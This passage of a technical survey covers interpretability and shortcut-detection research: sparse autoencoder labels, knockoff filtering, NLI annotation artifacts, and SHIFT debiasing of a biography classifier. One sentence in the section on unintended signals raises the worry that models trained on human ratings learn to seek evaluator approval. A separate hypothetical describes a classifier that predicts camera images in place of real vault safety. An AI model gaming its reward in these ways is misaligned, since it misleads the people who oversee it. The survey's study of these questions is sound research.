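A better score might have shown that "song titles" was a poor label for neuron 221, if many questions about songs left the neuron inactive. But a score calculated only on Quora could still be high for a label that fails on Wikipedia.

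### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Researchers now often study features, the directions that sparse autoencoders find, and have another language model label each one from its top examples. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, updated the comparison with random directions by training autoencoders in which some parts had to stay at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well labels fit the features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The rest of each autoencoder still learned from the data, so the features were not entirely random, but the result shows that a high score does not require learned directions.

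*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels by changing the language of the auditing sentences. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other exactly. Karne chose features of the language model Gemma-3-27B that had labels about meaning and responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The table shows how often these features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence.

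| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Karne selected the features by their response to English and Russian, so comparing Serbian with those languages is somewhat biased against Serbian. The comparison between Serbian's two scripts does not have this problem, and at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin.

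These labels were too broad, whereas "song titles" was wrong for neuron 221 outside Quora. The cause may also differ. Serbian in Cyrillic is rare on the web, and Karne suggests that the features respond best to the forms that were most common in training. If so, changing the auditing dataset revealed a real effect of the training data. The model may still represent the meaning of the Cyrillic sentences, since other features could respond in place of the ones that don't.

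### "Reasoning features" that respond to words

To find features that track reasoning, several research groups have compared activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But the solutions use words like "wait" and "let" more often. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to these words rather than to reasoning.

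They first explain why a sparse autoencoder might favour the words. When the autoencoder's directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty λ on activation size reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. For example, if a solution adds 3 units along a direction for "wait" and 0.5 units along each of 100 other directions, which vary with the content of the reasoning, an autoencoder with λ = 2 keeps 2 of the 3 units for "wait" and nothing from the other directions, although their combined length is 5. This argument takes the directions as given, while a real autoencoder also learns them.

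For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

Those figures include small effects, and the researchers counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations). Many supposed reasoning features therefore respond strongly to particular words, but the highest figures overstate how many.

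The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini had up to ten rounds to propose what pattern the feature responded to and try to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning sample that kept the reasoning but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", and none of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

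This is a demanding test, and a capable model with ten attempts might also find counterexamples to a feature that tracks its concept fairly well. Running the same procedure on features with undisputed meanings would show how often it rejects good ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many features. A mislabeled feature can also still affect performance. When Ma and colleagues amplified one of the supposed reasoning features, the accuracy of the model containing it fell from 37.9% to 13.6% on a set of difficult science questions.

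### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

If researchers test 32,000 features for a link with some property and accept a 5% risk of a false positive on each, they should expect about 1,600 links by chance alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to emotional pictures in a dead salmon. The 2025 paper reports that in an untrained copy of BERT with random weights, some components of the activations similarly seemed to track whether film reviews were positive.

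Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes controlling such errors with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. The investigator fits one classifier to the real features and their knockoffs together, and compares the weight of each feature, β, with the weight of its knockoff, β̃:

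*W*ⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

For a useless feature, *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below *q*, the investigator selects the features with *W* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

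Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With *q* = 0.1, the method selected 129 features. At most 11 features could have been equally strongly negative, since a twelfth would have raised the ratio from (1 + 11)/129, or 9.3%, to above 10%.

A feature that tracks sentiment can fail the test because other features already carry the same information, or because its link to sentiment is too weak to detect. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations therefore does not follow. The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which only roughly approximates features that are usually zero.

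Knockoffs guard against features that match the labels by chance, but they don't rule out artifacts of the dataset. If one studio's films tended to get good reviews in this dataset, a feature for the studio's name would have a real association with positive labels and could pass the test. More reviews from the same source would strengthen the evidence for that feature.

### Latent causal probing

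A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it might succeed by working out the answer itself from raw information that the model merely stores. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) proposes a way to separate what the language model learned from what the probe learned.

Researchers trained a language model on a million short texts about a robot on a grid. Each text gave the starting grid, the final grid and the commands, such as "move" and "turn right", that led from one to the other, but not the grids in between. They then trained probes on the model's activations to read the robot's position and direction at the intermediate steps.

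Suppose the activations contained only the list of commands. A powerful probe could learn the rules and track the robot without any help from the model. To control for this, Jin and Rinard invented rules in which the commands swap meanings, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left. They trained a second probe on the same activations to predict where the robot would be under these rules. Both sets of rules are equally hard to learn, so a probe that does all the work should do equally well on both. The model gets credit only for the difference:

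accuracy with the real rules − accuracy with the swapped rules

Random labels are a weaker control because they follow no rules that a probe could learn. The table gives approximate results for the most powerful probe.

| Intermediate states | Accuracy with the real rules | Advantage over the swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 commands | 51% | 15 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | 58% | 7 points |

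The training texts had 6 to 10 commands, so the model had seen final grids only after that many commands. The comparison with swapped rules suggests that the model knew less about the states in the second row, although accuracy alone would suggest that it knew more.

The method works here because Jin and Rinard wrote the rules that generated the data, so they could say what would have happened under different rules. They point out that this is hard for natural language, where it is unclear what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Their comparison also tests what the model encodes without testing whether the model uses it.

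### Varying the auditing dataset

Before calling a variable an artifact of training or a feature of the world, an investigator should audit the model on datasets from several sources. Keeping the results separate is better than pooling the sentences. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, the top ten of a combined list would have come entirely from one corpus, hiding the pattern in the other.

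The investigator can also design data to separate competing explanations. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, an account of a real mechanism should predict behaviour on data that preserve the mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. For neuron 221, such data could include questions about songs, written without quotation marks, and questions on other topics that contain them.

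An investigator should reject or narrow a label that fails on a new dataset, but the model may still use the variable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, stress that whether the model uses a direction is a separate question.

A variable may be a shortcut feature even if its label holds on every auditing dataset, like the detectors for Chinese watermarks in networks trained on ImageNet. Identifying it as a shortcut requires information about the training data or a test of the model's answers. The auditing datasets may also all miss the same cases. In Karne's study, features that responded to the same meaning in English and Russian often failed in Serbian.

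## Word cues in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers have looked for shortcuts in both the training data and the models' answers for this task. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. If the premise is true, "entailment" means that the hypothesis is also true, "contradiction" means that it is false, and "neutral" means that it could be either.

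One pair in MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, has the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". The correct label is "contradiction". A person compares the two sentences to see this, but a model could give the same answer just because the hypothesis contains "never".

### Habits of the people who wrote the sentences

Researchers paid crowd workers online to write the hypotheses for MNLI and an earlier dataset, SNLI. Each worker read a premise and wrote one sentence that must be true given the premise (an entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that must be false (a contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often wrote entailments by using vaguer words, neutral sentences by adding a purpose or cause, and contradictions by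 negating the premise.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". In SNLI, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and 54% of MNLI pairs, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Some phrases appear with only one label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all in contradictions. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in hypotheses written by language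 models instead of crowd workers.

### The HANS test set

Another cue is word overlap. Workers probably wrote many entailments by deleting words from the premise, so a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is often true. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set, HANS, to check whether models rely on this cue. In all 30,000 pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

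BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test pairs but labelled most HANS pairs "entailment". It never chose the right label when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

Training on MNLI does little to discourage the overlap rule, because 2,158 of its training pairs support the rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly with a second shortcut based on the negation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS.

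Results on HANS may overstate the problem, however. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found that BERT correctly classified 12.9% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS, but 82.5% of the non-entailment pairs with high word overlap in MNLI. HANS also includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of BERT's errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

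### Models trained on the same cues can differ

A model that sees both sentences may not rely on the cues that a hypothesis-only classifier has to use. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT with more extensive pretraining. They took pairs that simpler classifiers had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. She was in a green field in the original premise and on an ox in the Sahara in the new one.

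RoBERTa correctly labeled about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs, so it was usually using the premise. But when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment", it was right only 42% of the time. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

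Even copies of one model trained on the same data can differ in how much they rely on word overlap. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs, but their scores on the HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%.

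### How UNMASK tests a cue

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for cues and tested separately whether each cue is present in the data and whether a model relies on it.

First, the language model GPT-4o reads batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes patterns that seem unnecessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, the negation rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as "never", "no" and "didn't".

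The program then runs the rules on 5,000 training pairs, divided into two parts, and keeps a rule only if it is associated with the same label in both. The strength of the association is an odds ratio. The negation rule is true for 31.6% of contradictions and about 13.9% of other pairs, so its odds ratio is

(0.316 / 0.684) / (0.139 / 0.861) ≈ 2.86

The paper's introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but its tables give it for the whole list of words. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored highest on a mix of association strength, frequency and precision.

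The next step is to check the model's errors on pairs that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one associated with it, such as neutral pairs with "never" in the hypothesis. A model that relies on the cue should label these pairs "contradiction" more often than pairs without the cue.

Finally, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label independently. If *x* is the original pair, *x*′ the rewritten one and *y* the label associated with the cue, the shift in the tested model's probability is

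Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | *x*′) − *p*(*y* | *x*)

Suppose we change the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" to "You have failed to outwit me". This removes "never", but the premise still contradicts the hypothesis. If the model's probability for "contradiction" falls from 95% to 87%, the change, Δ*p*, is −0.08. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if the average change is below −0.03 and statistically significant.

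### Nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa

The procedure confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the result was the same in three training runs of each model. The table shows seven of the ten cues.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Rewritten pairs | BERT's average shift (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
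| More than half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
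| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The first four cues in the table occur in the "outwitted" pair. Its sentences share three words, which points to "entailment". The hypothesis has five words and the premise has three, which points to "neutral". The word "never" points to "contradiction". A model that relied on only one of these cues could give any of the three answers, depending on the cue.

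The last cue has the strongest association with a label, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model will rely on it. But they had only 27 rewritten pairs for this cue, and BERT's average shift was larger than for two of the confirmed cues. They estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so BERT may well rely on this cue.

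The fifth cue is better evidence, because the 78 rewrites that lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points had almost no effect on RoBERTa's. Both models were trained on MNLI, so an association in the data seems to have influenced BERT's answers but not RoBERTa's. RoBERTa had still failed the screen for this cue, as both models did for all ten, so someone who looked only at its errors would have concluded that it relied on the cue.

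### What else changes when an edit removes a cue

A rewrite can accidentally change the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 accepted entailment rewrites and judged that five no longer clearly had their original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a model correctly lowered its probability for the original label from 100% to 0% on one pair in ten, the average would fall by 10 points even if the model used no shortcut. The five cases were borderline, so the real effect is probably smaller, but most of the shifts in the table are only 7 to 15 points.

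The choice of pairs also makes a fall in probability likely. Every pair had the label associated with the cue and came from the models' training data. The models probably already gave that label a probability close to 100%, so almost any confusing rewrite would lower it. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, recommends comparing such edits with placebo edits, which make the same kind of change without affecting the suspected cue. Ravuru and Srivastava did not report such a comparison, although RoBERTa's stable answers on some cues suggest that rewriting alone does not always lower the probability.

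Word overlap is especially hard to isolate. GPT-4o often has to replace much of a sentence with synonyms or new phrasing so that the two sentences have no more than two words in common. These changes would also lower the confidence of a model that compares meanings but has an imperfect vocabulary.

When a pair contained several cues for the same label, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so the shift for one cue may include the effects of others. Ravuru and Srivastava tested how much this matters on a different task, spotting toxic online comments. For BERT, exclamations passed the test when GPT-4o removed them along with other cues, but not when it removed them alone. Ravuru and Srivastava did not repeat this stricter test on entailment.

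Sometimes a rewrite keeps part of the cue. In the paper's example, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal contains "neither" and "no one", and the rewritten version contains "cannot" and "unknown". The negation rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counted the negation as removed. If a model responds to negation in general, its output might hardly change after such an edit, and the test would then underestimate how much the model relies on negation.

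### Which cues are irrelevant to the task?

UNMASK uses GPT-4o to identify patterns that are unnecessary for the task, and GPT-4o can be wrong. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to two sets of film reviews, it proposed words such as "excellent" and "stupid" as cues for positive and negative reviews, but these words are part of what makes a review positive or negative. The editing test confirmed none of the cues it could test, five on one set and eight on the other, and the average shifts were below one percentage point.

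Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test works. But a rewrite that removes "excellent" must keep the review positive, so the model can still rely on other praise. The result shows that BERT did not need those words, but it may still use them when present. The experiment also involved only BERT and a single training run.

Researchers also disagree about negation and overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava treat them as logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and colleagues argue that negation is necessary but not sufficient, because nobody can label the "outwitted" pair correctly without noticing "never". A good model should change its answer if "never" is deleted, but it should also consider the premise rather than answer "contradiction" whenever "never" appears. The dataset artifact is therefore the excess of negation in contradictions, rather than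 negation itself, and that excess comes from the workers' habits.

### Accuracy after correction

Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to retrain the models. The method that worked best on HANS trains a small model on the cues alone alongside the main model, so the main model gains less from learning them. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. On HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

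This improvement is weak evidence that BERT had relied on the particular cues UNMASK found. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a simpler list of the single words most strongly associated with each label. With a version of the method without the extra weighting, this list raised BERT to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK's cues. A list of single words cannot express word overlap, the cue that HANS tests, yet this one produced most of the gain. The 60.5% comes from one training run and the 63.8% is an average of three, so the difference between the lists is uncertain.

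The two measures of reliance can also give different results. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups reduced the average shift from removing cues by 62%, but did not make BERT noticeably better on HANS.

### From rules to internal variables

UNMASK changes a model's input and records its output, so it does not identify internal variables. The nine confirmed rules may not correspond to nine variables, especially since three of them measure word overlap in slightly different ways. BERT might have one variable for overlap, or several that each respond to something related to overlap.

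Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied an older model trained on SNLI, searching for simple combinations of words and levels of word overlap between the two sentences that matched when each neuron was active. One neuron seemed to respond to pairs with more than 75% overlap, and its output weight favoured "entailment". But the match was loose, since only 12% of the pairs that had this much overlap or activated the neuron did both.

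Ravuru and Srivastava also tried erasing the directions for the confirmed cues from BERT's activations. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points, so those directions probably carried information the task requires. More selective changes may work better. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that newer models often complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", and that disabling some of their attention components largely corrects such errors. Researchers have made similar changes to a classifier that used gender to guess people's professions.

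## Gender as a stand-in for profession in a biography classifier

Erasing the directions for word cues from BERT lowered its accuracy on the task itself. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tests a more selective repair on a classifier that was meant to sort biographies by profession but sorted them by gender. In the paper's method, SHIFT ("Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming"), a person looks at what each important feature responds to and decides whether the classifier should use it.

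Marks and colleagues used only the biographies of professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. In their training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

In the training set, "professor" and "man" describe exactly the same people, so no statistic on those data can tell the two labels apart.

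The researchers built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They averaged the model's second-to-last-layer activations over all the words in each biography and trained a linear classifier on the averages, leaving the language model unchanged. On the balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched people's professions 61.9% of the time and their genders 87.4% of the time.

Those two figures show what it did when the cues conflicted. Let *a* be its accuracy at profession on male professors and female nurses, and *b* its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For people in the second pair of groups, an answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender, so

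profession accuracy = (*a* + *b*) / 2

gender accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

Solving these gives *a* = 99.3% and *b* = 24.5%. The classifier's predictions therefore matched gender rather than profession for about three in four of the female professors and male nurses. A perfect profession classifier would score 50% on gender.

### The indirect effect of a feature

Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on many parts of Pythia-70M. They wrote each list of activations *x* as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error ε:

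*x* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *b* + ε

Here *f*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, *v*ᵢ is its direction and *b* is a constant list. Because they kept ε in the calculation, the model behaved exactly as before until they changed one of the features.

They then measured how much the classifier depended on each feature. If *m* is the classifier's loss on a biography *x*, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, the feature's indirect effect is

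IE = *m*(*x* | do(*f*ᵢ = 0)) − *m*(*x*)

A positive value means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as its layer has activations, so testing them one at a time would take too long. A gradient gives a quick estimate for all of them together:

IE ≈ (∂*m*/∂*f*ᵢ) · (0 − *f*ᵢ)

This estimate can be far too low when the classifier is confident. Suppose a nurse's biography activates one feature at 2, and the log-odds of "nurse" are 1.5 times that activation. Setting the feature to zero lowers the probability of "nurse" from 95% to 50% and raises the loss by 0.64. The gradient estimate of that rise is only 0.14, because a small change hardly affects such a confident answer. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual activation, which gives 0.71 in this example.

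### Judging 67 features

The search left 67 features with large effects on the training biographies. To interpret each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most in The Pile, a large text collection, and looked at which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

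They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, with those features still at zero. The table gives the results on the balanced test set. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy at predicting profession among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
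|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT used no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

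The researchers could not run the same procedure on neurons because they couldn't tell what most of the neurons responded to, so they used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy. Even with this advantage, removing neurons worked much less well than SHIFT, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped with profession. When the researchers chose features in the same automatic way, they matched SHIFT's average accuracy but got lower accuracy on the worst group, so interpreting the features by hand was at least as useful as having the extra labels.

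An ordinary test set would have made the repair look harmful. According to the equations above, SHIFT lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.3% to 92.5% without retraining and to 95.1% with it.

In a 2025 revision of the paper, Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. Removing them raised accuracy at predicting profession from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining the classifier raised it to 95.0%. The activations still contained enough information to predict profession accurately, but the classifier needed new weights to use it.

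Retraining did not undo the repair in either model, even though the training set rewards any gender signal that remains. Gender accuracy stayed between 51% and 54%. These figures measure the classifier's answers, so they don't show that gender had disappeared from the activations.

### Unintended signals

Marks and colleagues argue that a signal like gender is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, regardless of how well it predicts the label. Most repair methods look for cues that predict the label less reliably in some of the data, so they can't detect an unwanted cue that is as reliable as the intended one. The researchers have the same concern about language models trained on human ratings, where seeking the evaluator's approval and behaving well may earn the same reward in every training example.

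The person who judges the features supplies two kinds of knowledge that the training set lacks, the first of which is about the environment. Gender is a real property of people, and most nurses are women. But gender and profession are perfectly linked in the training set only because of how the researchers chose the sample, and anyone who knows that male nurses exist can predict that the link will weaken outside it.

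The other kind of knowledge is about the goal. Suppose nurses and professors are equally common in some environment, and 90% of the nurses and half of the professors are women. A man is then five times as likely to be a professor as a nurse, so the most accurate classifier would use gender. An employer who uses the classifier to sort job applications might still forbid this, because it would count against every male nurse. More data about the environment would not settle whether the employer is right.

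The experiment tested only the easier situation, a balanced test set on which gender did not help predict profession. Removing gender was therefore bound to improve accuracy if the removal did little other damage. Where gender does help predict profession, removing it could lower accuracy, and the user would have to decide whether to accept that.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) show that which signal is unwanted depends on the goal. They trained a classifier on Gemma-2-2B with the same kind of biographies as before, of male professors and female nurses, and it relied mostly on profession. They therefore made gender the intended label and removed the features for profession. In their best result, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% and profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%.

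How much a classifier relied on each signal also depended on training details such as batch size, the number of biographies it saw between updates. With large batches, the classifier on Gemma-2-2B had a gender accuracy below 55%. Smaller batches made it rely on the two signals more evenly.

Researchers often use the word "spurious" in this goal-dependent way. According to Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, "spurious" conventionally describes a non-causal statistical link that arises from coincidence or confounding, but machine-learning researchers also judge a correlation by its effects on the model and by their own aims. Both uses fit this case. The perfect link between gender and profession is an artifact of the sample whichever label the user wants, and the user's goal determines which variable is the shortcut.

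### Deleting the gendered words

The biographies may be too easy a test of SHIFT. A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that ten of the 55 removed features belonged to the model's embedding, the list of numbers that represents each word before the first layer processes it. Removing only those ten raised accuracy at predicting profession to 85.6% and worst-group accuracy to 72.3%, nearly as high as when all 55 were removed. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5% respectively.

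The same post describes a repair that needs no autoencoder: deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies. A linear classifier then trained on the first layer of Pythia-70M identified profession with 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Some gender cues must have survived the deletion, since one of the sample biographies says that a nurse called Alison is "the mother of two". The deletion worked less well on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, where accuracy was 86.5%.

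Deleting words requires someone to know that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT could reveal this to someone who had not suspected it. But anyone who read a few dozen training biographies would probably notice that every professor was a man. The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, and that SHIFT might still be useful when the unwanted signal is not tied to particular words.

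### When a person cannot tell

The judgements were easy because a feature for "she" looks very different from a feature for "nurse". Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, expects the method to fail when the intended and unintended concepts are similar. Suppose one classifier detects whether a statement is true and another detects whether smart people believe it. Both classifiers give the same answers on statements that people can check. A feature for "true" would activate on the same sentences as a feature for "true according to smart humans", so a person reading those sentences could not tell the two features apart.

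Marks thinks SHIFT is more likely to work when the unwanted reasoning involves a distinctive subject. For example, if a classifier is supposed to report whether a vault's contents are safe but only predicts what the cameras will show, its answers will probably depend on features about cameras.

A reader of the post questioned whether SHIFT works without examples that separate gender from profession, since the researchers interpreted the features using text from The Pile, which presumably includes male nurses. Marks replied that the biographies alone would have been enough, because some features visibly respond only to female pronouns. The biographies could not strictly rule out a feature that responds only to female pronouns referring to nurses, but Marks considers that implausible. The choice of text could matter more for subtler features, as it did for the BERT neuron that seemed to detect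 song titles.

Some features may also mix gender and profession. A feature that responds to "maternity", for example, could reflect a nurse's ward or a mother's leave, so keeping it would preserve some information about gender and removing it would discard some information about nursing. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025), the best way to choose which features to ablate in Gemma-2-9B depended on the bias. Choosing features by their effect on the output reduced gender and racial stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to recognise the demographic associations of names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

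An autoencoder can also miss part of the signal. In Pythia-70M, the error term ε contained between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and SHIFT did not remove it. With Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also kept some features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text, because they could not interpret them, although such features can strongly affect the output. Any gender information in the error term or these features would remain after the repair.

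### An automated judge

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that they could use SHIFT to compare many autoencoders. For each feature, Claude saw five passages that activated it and five words that it made more likely, then rated its relation to each listed concept from 0 to 4. They scored an autoencoder by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

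score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the first experiment of Marks and colleagues, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 60 examples they had labelled by hand. Claude often gave a rating of 0 to features that were related to a concept. If it misses a feature's connection to nursing, the procedure may delete something useful. Still, scores with and without Claude's filter correlated at 0.81, so its mistakes did not greatly change which autoencoders looked best.

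Automation leaves the choice of goal with people. The researchers told Claude which concepts to rate and decided which label the classifier should predict.

They also found that one better autoencoder could replace several older ones. In their version of the Pythia-70M experiment, removing features from the embedding and layers 0 to 4 with standard autoencoders raised accuracy at predicting profession from 59% to 88%. A single autoencoder of a newer design, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, reached 90% at layer 4. Good results therefore do not require removing features from the embedding, though the layer 4 features might still respond to individual words such as "she".

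### A faster search

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoids calculating indirect effects. It trains a new linear classifier directly on the autoencoder's feature activations *z*, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights *w* to zero:

minimise loss(*y*, *w*·*z*) + λ‖*w*‖₁

A person then judges the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. Because the new classifier takes only the features as input, it also omits any information in the error term. It replaces the original classifier, so its weights do not explain what the original relied on.

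The table compares it with SHIFT, both with retraining. The table also includes a simpler method, which trains a classifier on how similar a biography's activations are to those for each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

| Method | Pythia-70M: profession | Worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 93.1% | 89.0% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 94.2% | 88.7% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
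| Keywords | 83.3% | 67.7% | 94.7% | 91.5% |

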